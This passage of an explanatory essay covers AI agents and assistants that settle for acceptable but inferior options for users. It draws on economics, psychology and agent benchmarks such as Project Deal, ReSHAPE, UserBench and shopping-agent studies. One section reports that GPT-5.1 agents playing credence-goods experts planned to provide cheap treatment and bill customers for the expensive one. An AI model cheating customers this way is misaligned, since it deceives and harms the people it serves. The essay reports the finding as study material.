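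A learner can reduce the bias by reacting more slowly to bad results, or by trying options that look inferior. Denrell and March point out that such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. An assistant that did this would sometimes give the person a lunch it expects to be worse, unless it could show them the alternatives instead.

### A thousand contented tenants

Even a developer with records from many users, rather than from a single tenant, sees outcomes only for the cases that somebody selected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid the money, but it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid it.

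Suppose an assistant serves 1,000 tenants in a city with plenty of flats like A and B. Half the tenants give commute a weight of 0.7, and the other half give that weight to quiet. All of them accept any flat worth 6 or more. The developer compares three ways of assigning the flats.

| Assignment | Tenants who accept | Average forgone value |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenant gets the flat they would prefer | 100% | 0 |
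| Everyone gets a flat like A | 100% | 0.8 |
| Each tenant gets the flat they would like less | 100% | 1.6 |

The acceptance rate is the same for the best assignment and the worst, so data from a million more tenants would not show which is better. If the developer trains the next version of the assistant to maximise acceptance, the training will not favour better assignments.

Developers also learn from what users do without being asked for a rating, such as copying a chatbot's response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems with such data. A satisfied user may not copy a response, so a lack of feedback doesn't mean the response was bad. Some responses are also more likely than others to prompt any action. The paper argues that existing methods can handle either problem alone but not both together. In the flat example, even a perfect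 solution to both would only give the developer an accurate record of which tenants were content, not of whether a better flat was available.

### When the AI misreads the menu

So far the assistant has known which flats were available. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an AI that may misread the menu before it chooses. For instance, if someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, the AI may recommend one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly. It may also overlook options on the menu.

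In the model, the AI replaces the true menu with its own interpretation and picks the option it ranks highest there. An observer sees the true menus and the picks, but not the interpretations. The basic assumption is that adding options to the true menu never removes any from the AI's interpretation.

An observer can then detect search loss by comparing picks from a short list and a longer one that contains it. Suppose an assistant picks A from a list of A and B, but picks B from a list of all four flats. It considered A on the short list, so by the assumption it also considered A on the long one. Since it picked B there, it must rank B higher. It therefore can't have considered B on the short list, or it would have picked B.

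Selection loss leaves a different pattern. Suppose the assistant picks flat B when it is the only one on the list, but picks flat A when both are listed. It must have considered B both times, so it ranks B below A. If the person prefers B, the assistant has misjudged their preference.

A single pick reveals neither problem, and even many picks may leave much of the AI's ranking unknown. Kops and Tsakas give an example in which the recommendations show that the AI prefers x to y, but not where it ranks z. All of an AI's recommendations can suit a person even though its ranking differs from theirs, and the difference may only matter when a new option becomes available.

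An observer can always recover the AI's full ranking and interpretation only under a much stronger assumption, which implies that the AI never drops an option and either reads each one correctly or mistakes it for exactly one other. The assistant that overlooks B doesn't meet this assumption. If the AI always picks something on the menu but may skip other options without any pattern, an observer can learn nothing about its ranking from its picks. A developer could at least test an assistant on many overlapping menus, which someone looking for one flat can't do.

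### Credence goods and honest mistakes

Economists call goods and services "credence goods" when buyers cannot judge their quality even after buying them. Car repairs and medical treatment are common examples. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the car needed the new part.

The tenant finds out what flat A is like by living in it, but cannot judge whether it was the best flat for them. The assistant's advice is therefore a credence good, even though the flat is not.

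Most research on credence goods is about cheating. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) lists three kinds: providing too little treatment, providing too much, and charging for a more expensive treatment than the customer received. A patient who gets too little treatment is still ill and may well complain, but one who recovers after an unnecessary operation is in much the same position as the person in flat A.

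Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, play both experts and customers. In single-round markets without rules, experts always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, whether they had no stated objective or were told to maximise their own payoff. This cheating almost disappeared when the researchers told experts to care only about fairness or the total payoff for both sides.

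This would not help the person in A, whose assistant is already trying to serve their interests. The simulated experts received a free, perfect diagnosis of every customer's problem, so they could cheat customers but could not misread them. The flat assistant fails at the diagnosis. An investigator who suspects an expert of cheating can look for evidence that the expert knew better, but the flat example has no such evidence, because only the person knew how much they valued quiet and only the assistant knew that B existed.

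Rules against cheating may miss honest mistakes for the same reason. In the simulated markets, a liability rule that forced experts to solve the customer's problem ended under-treatment, and all the customers returned. A similar rule for letting assistants might compensate tenants whose flats fall below their threshold, but the tenant in A would have no claim because A meets theirs.

### Other people's experience

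One reply is that the person doesn't need to try B if somebody else has. Another tenant might rent B and report that it is very quiet, and the assistant can use that report next time. Reviews already work like this, and AI assistants could collect and summarise far more of them than a person could read.

However, reviewers are also choosing what looks best to them. Denrell notes that customers avoid products with poor reviews, so a few undeserved bad reviews can last longer than undeserved good ones. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) analysed people who choose one after another, seeing all earlier results, and found limits on how likely such a group is to miss the better option.

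Letting people try several times does not solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each make a short series of choices between two options with unknown success rates. One example is people who make several attempts at a task with an AI and share their experiences. Users have a reason to experiment because they can benefit from what they learn, but each experiments only as much as suits them. For any fixed number of attempts per user, there is a chance that the group gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries. Total losses then grow in proportion to the number of users. This holds whether users care about the sum of their results, the best one or the worst one.

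*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) studies a richer market with AI shopping assistants in mind. Consumers arrive one at a time and pay to check whether a firm meets their needs, and later consumers learn the results through the market. In the long run, each firm is either "learned", meaning its true quality is known in the market, or "lost", meaning opinions of it have fallen so low that nobody checks it again.

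The simulations included 15 firms and 5,000 consumers. In every setting where the market lost firms, most of the losses were mistakes, caused by an early run of failed checks. The results also partly support the reply, because cheaper checks reduced these losses, and at the lowest costs nearly all the firms survived. An AI assistant that makes searching almost free could therefore help more good options survive.

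More thorough checks helped less reliably, and their benefit depended on how much detail the market recorded. When consumers could check all five requirements, an average of 13.3 firms survived if the market recorded which requirements each firm had passed or failed, compared with 6.7 if it recorded only whether the firm had passed overall. "The tenant accepted A" is the less useful kind of feedback, since it omits that the commute was excellent and the noise only tolerable.

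A satisfied consumer also has less to miss in the model than in the market for flats. In the model, any product that meets their need is worth the same to them before price is considered, so they can miss a cheaper product but not a more suitable one. Even under this assumption, the market can lose good options.

The assistant can learn from other people's reports that B exists and how quiet it is, which helps with search loss. These reports are less useful for selection loss, because a stranger's delight in B doesn't show how much this person cares about quiet. Records from tenants who had compared both kinds of flat could help with that. If they showed that people who complain about slow trains often choose quiet anyway, the assistant would be more careful about drawing conclusions from the complaint.

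Differences between people's circumstances can also provide some of the information that deliberate experiments would. Slivkins and his co-authors note that greedy learners can succeed when the situations they face are varied enough and an option's value depends on its features in a simple way. Some tenants will rent a quiet flat because nothing near a station is available, and their ratings would help an assistant estimate how much people like them value quiet. But if one assistant uses the same reversed weights for a whole city, and there are enough flats like A for everyone, no tenant will live in B and be able to report on it.

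## Whether people notice options they were never shown

The tenant in flat A could still correct the assistant by asking whether it had seen anything quieter. They would have to suspect that a flat like B exists, even if they didn't know about B itself. Psychologists have tested whether people think of alternatives nobody has pointed out. A more recent experiment studied people whose AI agents got them worse prices than a stronger agent would have.

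### Other uses for the money

*Opportunity Cost Neglect* (Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, 2009) describes one of its authors shopping for a stereo. He could not decide between a $1,000 Pioneer and a $700 Sony. After nearly an hour, the salesman asked whether he would rather have the Pioneer, or the Sony and $300 worth of CDs, and the author bought the Sony almost immediately. He could have worked out the $300 difference at any point, but he hadn't thought of it as money to spend on something else.

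The researchers then tested whether other buyers overlook the same thing. In one experiment, 150 students imagined finding a DVD they had long wanted on sale for $14.99. The alternative to buying it was worded as "Not buy" for some students and as the equivalent "Keep the $14.99 for other purchases" for the others. Of the students who saw "Not buy", 75% said they would buy the DVD, compared with 55% of those reminded that they could keep the money for other purchases.

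In six further experiments, people chose between a cheaper and a more expensive product, and some of them received a reminder.

| Participants | Products | Reminder | Chose the cheaper one without the reminder | Chose it with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 people online | iPods at $299 and $399 | "leaving you $100 in cash" | 37% of buyers | 73% of buyers |
| 88 students, using real money | Mugs at $3.99 and $10 | $6.01 left over to spend on something else | 40% | 60% |
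| 110 business students | Stereos at $700 and $1,000 | "leaving you $300" | 59% | 82% |
| 235 students, choosing straight away or after listing pros and cons | The same stereos | "leaving you $300 in cash" | 66% straight away, 70% after a list | 87% straight away, 86% after a list |
| 150 students | Phones $20 apart | Listing things they would like to buy for about $20 | 30% | 47% |
| 300 people online | The same stereos | "leaving you $300 in cash" | 41% of spendthrifts, 65% of tightwads | 87% of spendthrifts, 80% of tightwads |

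Participants might have taken the reminder as a hint to be thrifty. The phone experiment makes this less likely, because people listed the things they wanted in what looked like an unrelated questionnaire. Any separate mention of $300 might also make the price difference stand out more. To test this, some of the business students saw the more expensive stereo described as costing "$300 more", and 51% of them chose the cheaper one, about the same as when the difference wasn't mentioned. That comparison is slightly imperfect, because the version with the reminder also listed the stereos in the opposite order.

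Writing down advantages and disadvantages before choosing a stereo did not lead many students to consider other purchases. Only 13% of those without a reminder mentioned anything else they could buy, compared with 30% of those with the reminder. Tightwads, who find spending painful, responded less to the reminder than spendthrifts did, perhaps because they already think about what else they could do with the money.

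Later experiments have mostly found the same effect, but a much smaller one. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments, which had 12,093 participants in total. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original paper. Without the original experiments, it fell to 0.16. For consumer purchases outside the original paper, a reminder changed the odds of a choice by a factor of 1.46. With an effect of that size, the share buying the DVD would drop from 75% to about 67%, instead of the 55% in the original experiment.

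Maguire and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left weak or contrary results unpublished, although they disappeared once the original experiments were excluded. Almost all the experiments asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation, and only the one with mugs involved a real purchase.

People also overlook other uses for money when the money isn't their own. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, asked 957 people, a mix of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care, to act as policymakers. A reminder of other uses for the money made them six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme. Being short of money doesn't seem to prevent this neglect either. Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues, in *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, ran five large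 experiments and found no support for Frederick and colleagues' suggestion that very poor people might be keenly aware of what they give up with each purchase.

### Forgetting an option and never hearing of it

The participants in these experiments all knew that money can buy other things, so they learned nothing new from the reminders. The experiments are about known options that people did not think of, whereas the tenant has never heard of Flat B. People who overlook alternatives they already know about seem unlikely to imagine ones they don't, but the experiments did not test this inference.

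The average effect reflects only the people whose choice changed after the reminder. Someone who hadn't thought about other uses for $14.99, but still wanted the DVD after being reminded, would not add to it, so the small effect doesn't show that most people consider their alternatives.

A change in people's choices also doesn't show that they now choose better. The reminders led people to buy cheaper things, and some of them might have been happier with the expensive stereo. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge that buyers rarely regret choosing the better and more expensive product. They argue that this isn't conclusive, because people may find it even harder to think about what they gave up after the purchase. They cite research on more than 2,200 comments about regretted purchases, only two of which came close to considering what else the money could have bought. If tenants are similar,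 the assistant would learn very little about B by asking them after a year whether they regret renting A.

The alternative that comes to mind also matters. In another experiment, Frederick and colleagues found that mentioning the spare $300 had much less effect when they suggested spending it on a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. A tenant who imagines other flats as dingy won't be very curious about them.

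### Branches missing from a list

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested a situation closer to the tenant's by showing people a list with large parts missing. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start, and participants estimated how many of every 100 such failures had each cause.

The full tree listed six causes (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and "all other problems". Some participants saw a tree with only three of the six causes. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who noticed that half the causes were missing should have given a much larger share to "all other problems".

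*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for college students and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Number of people | Causes removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if people had allowed for the missing causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
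| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from students who saw the full tree, with all six causes. They assigned a combined 39 percentage points to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those three causes were left off the tree, "all other problems" gained only 6.2 of those points, or about 16%. The rest went to the causes still shown. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

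The second group of students moved about 28% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the mechanics moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better on these figures, but there were very few of them, and they still did not account for more than half of what was missing. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

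This kind of error could lead someone to stop searching too early. Suppose there is a 46.8% chance that another afternoon of viewings will turn up a flat as good as B, but the tenant, looking at a shortlist, puts the chance at 14%. The afternoon would gain them 0.75 points on average (0.468 × 1.6), but they expect only 0.22. If they value the afternoon at 0.3 points, as in the earlier example, they will stay at home when they ought to keep looking. The percentages are for car faults, and nobody has measured them for flats.

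The participants had a better chance than the tenant of noticing a gap. The mechanics already knew that ignition systems fail, so they could recall causes missing from the list, whereas the tenant has no memory of B. Participants also had to estimate how much the list left out, and few letting agents ask tenants to do that.

On the other hand, they may have had some reason to trust the list. Someone who assumed that whoever drew the fault tree knew about cars would expect it to include the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, along with two others. One was availability, meaning that the missing causes don't come to mind. The other was ambiguity, meaning that people aren't sure what a heading covers and might, for instance, count an ignition fault under "battery".

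If a tenant trusts an AI assistant's shortlist because the assistant is good at searching, learning that it checked only one letting site might prompt them to look further. If other flats don't come to mind, that warning would help less, and somebody would have to show them another flat.

### Four markets for the same belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold things for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each participant had a budget of $100. An agent with instructions based on the interview then traded for them for a week without consulting them.

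Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people later exchanged the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after completing a survey.

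The table compares Opus with Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more with Opus | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher with an Opus seller | 0.057 |
| Sale price of the same item, by seller | $2.68 higher with an Opus seller | 0.030 |
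| Sale price of the same item, by buyer | $2.45 lower with an Opus buyer | 0.015 |
| Average fairness rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku | – |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher with Opus | 0.378 |
| Which bundle of deals people ranked higher | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 0.345 |

The price differences are large relative to the median sale price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Participants in the real market averaged about 5.4 deals each. At roughly $2.50 a deal, a person with the weaker agent would lose around $14, not counting the deals the agent failed to make.

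The estimates are imperfect because the completed deals weren't a random sample. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, the figures could overstate the effect on price. The direction of the effect still seems fairly secure, since among 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

Participants could not easily have made up for a weak agent with better instructions. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they paid or how likely their items were to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set.

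### Whether the participants noticed

The Decoder's article *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* says that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". Anthropic writes in one place that they didn't notice and in another, more cautiously, that they didn't seem to notice.

The survey is too small to establish whether people notice options they were never shown. Only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 61% of them preferred their Opus bundle. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Even if it were 70%, a survey of this size would give a statistically significant result only about half the time.

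The satisfaction ratings have the same problem. A difference of 0.217 points with a p-value of 0.378 is compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to an advantage of about 0.7 points for Opus, which would be noticeable on a seven-point scale. A person could also know they had paid $2.45 too much for a second-hand book and barely lower their rating of the deal.

The fairness ratings may not measure the loss at all, although they look more convincing because they are almost identical. Anthropic describes the scale as running from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. If the parties are the buyer and the seller, Haiku buyers who pay too much would push the average one way and Haiku sellers who get too little would push it the other, so it could stay close to 4 even if everyone noticed. A deal can also be fair but worse than another, much as the tenant can be right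 that A is a decent flat. A seller might well think $38 is a reasonable price for a broken bike and still prefer $65.

The participants also knew more than the tenant does. Before they rated or ranked anything, Anthropic showed them the results from all four markets. They did not know which model had represented them, but someone whose bike sold for $38 in one market could see that it had sold for more in another. If they still failed to spot the better bundle, a person who sees only one result would presumably do no better. But the experiment had no group who saw only one result, so it can't show how much the comparison helped.

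The 11 people who ranked the Haiku bundle higher may have been right. The four markets produced different purchases and sales, and a person might reasonably give up a few dollars to get a lamp they liked. By their own ranking, these 11 lost nothing by having the weaker agent.

Alternatively, if the Opus bundle really was better for all 28, comparing whole bundles is a poor way to find out what is better for people. If people pick the better bundle only 61% of the time, each choice multiplies the odds that the chosen bundle is better by about 1.5, compared with 9 in the earlier example of flats A and B.

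### Bad bargains and misread priorities

Participants with Haiku lost money because their agents bargained less well, not because the agents misunderstood what the participants wanted. In Anthropic's example of a lab-grown ruby, the Haiku agent asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. This is closer to search loss than to selection loss, because the Haiku agent never had a $65 offer to turn down.

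This experiment could have missed a serious misreading of what someone wanted. Opus and Haiku agents worked from the same interview, so if Claude had misunderstood the person at that stage, both would have pursued the wrong things. Comparing the two models shows only the losses they don't share. An assistant that thinks the tenant cares most about their commute would pick A whether it bargained well or badly, and a stronger model might only get A at a lower rent.

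One participant did notice a mistake. When he collected his purchases, he found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. As Anthropic remarks, Claude had judged his taste very accurately, but it had missed how little a second identical snowboard would be worth to him. He could recognise the mistake because he had the first snowboard at home. If the agent had bought him a decent jacket when he would have much preferred boots he was never shown, he might have been pleased with the jacket and not noticed the mistake.

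Anthropic could measure the lost money because it ran the same market four times and every seller would rather have $65 than $35. An experimenter could also run the search for a flat four times, but if the rents were equal, nobody could say which result was best without knowing how much the tenant cared about quiet.

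## How often AI agents settle for an acceptable option

Researchers can directly measure the value an AI agent misses if they invent both the market and the customer. Several recent experiments do this by having the agent choose from a list of options the researchers wrote.

### Plans that the request rules out

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* describes the setting closest to the flat example. It assumes that people write requests before they have seen what is available, and so rule out options they would gladly take. Suppose the person looking for a flat asks for a commute score of at least 6. That allows A and D but excludes B, which scores 5, so an assistant that follows the request exactly will never find B, the flat they would like best.

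The researchers built 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks like this. In each, a program plays the user based on a hidden profile of six preferences, some more important than others. The profile gives every possible plan a utility, mostly between −1 and 1, where 0 means the plan is about as good as the user expected. Strengths can make up for weaknesses, but the user always rejects a plan that breaks one condition, the deal-breaker. The agent sees only a request, which contains the deal-breaker, a budget and a limit on something the user doesn't care much about. That limit excludes better plans.

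One task is a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah, with a budget of $1,400. The user asks for restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average, but cares little about this and a lot about meal prices, which the user doesn't mention. Only three of the 23 restaurants list two cuisines or fewer, and two of those charge over $100 for a meal for two. The best trip that meets the request has a utility of 0.19. Another trip, with cheaper restaurants that list up to three cuisines, has a utility of 0.40 and stays under budget.

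The agent can revise the request before anyone plans the trip. It has ten units of feedback and uses one each time it asks the user a question or shows them a plan to accept or reject. It can look through the available options without using any. A separate AI planner, which can't talk to the user, then searches for a plan that meets the revised request. An ideal revision would add the trade-off that the user left out. For the flats, it could require a commute score of at least 6, or at least 5 if the quiet score is at least 9, so that B is no longer excluded.

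The researchers measure the recall and precision of each request. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that the request allows, and precision is the share of allowed plans that the user would accept. Both measures give more weight to plans further from the user's acceptance threshold, so excluding an excellent plan lowers recall more than excluding a barely acceptable one.

The table shows the results for travel. The planner was either Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, or GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

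| Request given to the planner | Recall | Precision | User accepts the plan (Gemini) | User accepts the plan (GPT-6 Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's original request | 0.8% | 12.5% | 12% | 14% |
| Requests revised by 14 AI agents | 5% to 32% | 5% to 28% | 31% on average | 30% on average |
| The original with the missing trade-off added | 53.8% | 26.5% | 55% | 47% |
| No conditions at all | 100% | 0.5% | 8% | 11% |

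Adding one trade-off to the request made the Gemini planner more than four times as likely to deliver a plan that the user would accept. The agents' own revisions also helped, and the best of them led to an accepted plan 47% of the time. But no agent's requests allowed more than 32% of the acceptable plans, by weight. In the shopping tasks, no agent's requests allowed more than about 13%, while the request with the trade-off added allowed 53%.

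The agents spent about three quarters of their actions asking questions or checking plans themselves, and only about a tenth showing plans to the user. To test whether this mattered, the researchers restricted Gemini 3.6 Flash to one approach at a time and compared F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if recall and precision are both high. Gemini scored 5.3 when it asked questions and 15.0 when it showed the user plans from outside the request, a gain of 9.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2 points from showing such plans instead of asking questions.

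The comparison puts asking at a slight disadvantage because the agent could ask about only one feature at a time, and only which way the user leaned or whether the feature mattered to them. In the Savannah task, an agent limited to such questions asked all ten it was allowed and then submitted the original request unchanged. It could not ask whether the user would accept more cuisines in return for cheaper meals, which a good travel agent might have asked first. Showing plans led to an accepted plan only 35% of the time, about the same as when Gemini 3.6 Flash was free to mix approaches (31% to 36%).

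### A stricter user than the tenant

These acceptance rates don't mean that most real travellers would have complained. The simulated user rejects any plan whose utility is more than 0.05 below that of the best plan the original request allows. On the ten-point scale used for the flats, that margin would be about 0.25. If the person's request had allowed flat B, which is worth 7.8, the threshold would be 7.55, and flat A would be rejected even though the person would take it without complaint.

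Many of the rejected plans may therefore be like flat A. With the original request, the Gemini planner delivered no plan in about a third of the travel tasks and a plan that the user rejected in 54%. The rejected plans all respected the deal-breaker and the budget, and their only fault was that the request allowed something better. The plans delivered for the original requests had an average utility of 0.156, which is better than the users expected, so a real traveller who never saw the alternatives might have been pleased with many of them.

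The utilities also give a rough estimate of how much the user could lose. The best plan allowed by the original request had an average utility of 0.276, while a better plan identified for each task, which the missing trade-off would allow, averaged 0.375. Keeping to the original request therefore lowered the user's utility by at least about 0.10 on average, since even better plans may have existed. The user would still have accepted a plan that only just met their threshold, which would have been about 0.15 worse than the better plan.

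Adding the trade-off to the request did not recover all of this value, and the Gemini planner's plans averaged only 0.217. The planner had no information about the user beyond the request. It was also a satisficer by design, like Simon's house seller. Its task ended with the first valid plan it submitted that met the conditions, so it had no reason to keep looking for the best one.

### Second-best or simply wrong

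*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, distinguishes the best option from one that is merely good enough. Agents chose flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants for simulated travellers. Each category had one best option, three other correct ones, ten wrong ones and five that were incomplete or irrelevant. An option was correct if it met all of the traveller's preferences, and the best option was the most cost-effective of those. An agent scored 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another correct one and 0 for anything else.

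The travellers started with vague requests and only hinted at their preferences when asked. For example, one who wanted a direct flight might say they kept a tight schedule. The table shows the four models with the highest scores when they could name only one option for each aspect. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Chose the best option | Chose another correct option | Chose a wrong option or none |
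|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 15.7% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% | 8.3% | 67.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.0% | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.8% | 7.0% | 78.2% |

GPT-4o chose a correct option 36.1% of the time. It lost about 67 of 100 possible points, mostly for choosing wrong options, and only 3 for choosing a correct option that wasn't the best. But the researchers chose to score the best option 1 and a second-best option 0.8, so these points don't measure how much a user would lose by getting a second-best hotel.

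When the models chose a correct option, GPT-4o chose the best one about 57% of the time and Claude about 82%. Choosing at random among the correct options would have found the best one at most a third of the time. Settling for second best was therefore a fairly small problem here, at least as the benchmark defines it.

That definition may hide some cases like flat A. An option counts as wrong if it fails even one of the traveller's preferences, but a real traveller who prefers direct flights might accept a stopover if the ticket were much cheaper. So some of the 64% might be choices a real person would have accepted, but the published rates don't show how many.

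The agents also seem to have lost more by choosing poorly than by searching poorly. A valid search returned all the options together, so an agent that searched correctly normally saw the best one. When GPT-4o could name several options for each aspect, the best was among them 65% of the time. With this setting, it uncovered only 15% of the travellers' preferences, compared with 27% when it could name just one option. Presumably the longer list made up for knowing less about the traveller.

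All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Newer models in the ReSHAPE tests, such as Claude Opus 4.6, still left out most of the acceptable plans. But ReSHAPE used a different task, so the two sets of results don't show how much agents have improved.

### Taking the first offer

Agents can also lose value when they know exactly what the customer wants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers. Each agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with the businesses' own AI agents, received proposals and paid for one. The requests listed the items and amenities the customer wanted, such as empanadas and free parking, so the agent had little to misread.

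The agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least extreme, took the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were satisficing instead of really comparing the offers.

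Taking the first proposal is a loss only if a later one is better. A related test of search result order used three identical businesses. If the proposals were also equally good, the customers lost nothing, and the result shows only that order affects the agents' choices. Taking the first proposal would still hurt customers in a market where offers differ.

Another experiment in the same market did measure a loss. The researchers varied how many search results each agent received and added up the customers' utilities. When the number of results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the total fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

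More choice can leave customers worse off, even though an agent can ignore the extra results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with longer lists contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and then accept them. They also suspect that longer lists confuse some models. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses didn't generally lead to better results.

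Customers would probably have noticed much of this loss. In the simulation, an order is worth something to the customer only if it includes everything they asked for, and it is then worth twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $10 on average, such an order is worth $20.

| What the agent orders | Price | Customer's utility | Loss compared with the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest suitable meal | $8 | $12 | $0 |
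| A more expensive suitable meal | $11 | $9 | $3 |
| A meal at a restaurant without the parking they asked for | $9 | −$9 | $21 |

The customer who pays $11 may never learn that another restaurant was cheaper, while the one who needs parking will discover on arrival that there is none. In this example, one unsuitable order lowers the total by as much as seven overpriced ones, so a 65% fall probably comes more from unsuitable orders, or from agents failing to order at all, than from customers unknowingly paying too much.

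The researchers also ran a test in which they gave each agent only the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came very close to the best possible total, which suggests that most of their earlier loss was search loss.

### When one product is clearly better

The clearest evidence that agents overlook better options comes from a simulated online shop. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products in two rows of four. In some tests, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher customer rating, which made it the best choice whatever the shopper's tastes.

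Agents often failed to choose a slightly better product. When one product was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive one in more than 63% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in more than 25%. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o chose a lower-rated one 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 28.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Newer models generally did better, and all the models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

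The agents therefore made the most mistakes when there was least to lose. On a $20 product, a 1% discount is worth 20 cents, so an agent that misses it 63% of the time costs the shopper about 13 cents per purchase on average. Counting how often an agent picks a worse option, without measuring how much worse it was, can make the problem look much bigger than it is.

A product's position on the page also had a large effect. Allouah and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner of a page of identical products, and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. The shopper loses nothing if the products are identical, but if they differ, the agent may pass over a better one because of its position.

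The researchers estimate that, for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise it by only about 17%. The experiments used fairly small price changes, so the doubling is an extrapolation. It also seems to conflict with the simpler tests, in which agents were much better at spotting a 10% discount than a 1% one. Position may matter more when products differ in several ways and none is obviously best.

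Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. They also favoured particular positions when they received the products as a plain ranked list instead of a web page, so the effect doesn't seem to come from how they read the screen. More recently, Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position mainly affected the choices of agents set to lower reasoning effort. Two people using the same model could therefore lose different amounts because of a setting that neither may know about.

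In the main shopping experiments, the agents had no information about the individual shopper and were told to choose something suitable for a typical person. They still disagreed about what that was: Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. A shopper who let an agent decide could get a different watch by switching models, and would probably be satisfied with either.

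### What medical advice leaves out

AI systems that only give advice can also leave out the best option. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduces a medical benchmark that covers harm from missing recommendations as well as from bad ones. It contains 100 clinical cases, each with ten variations. 29 doctors made 12,747 judgements about whether actions would help or harm the patients, so the researchers can tell when an AI system fails to mention something useful. They also compare each system with doing nothing, a natural baseline for a patient who might otherwise have received no advice.

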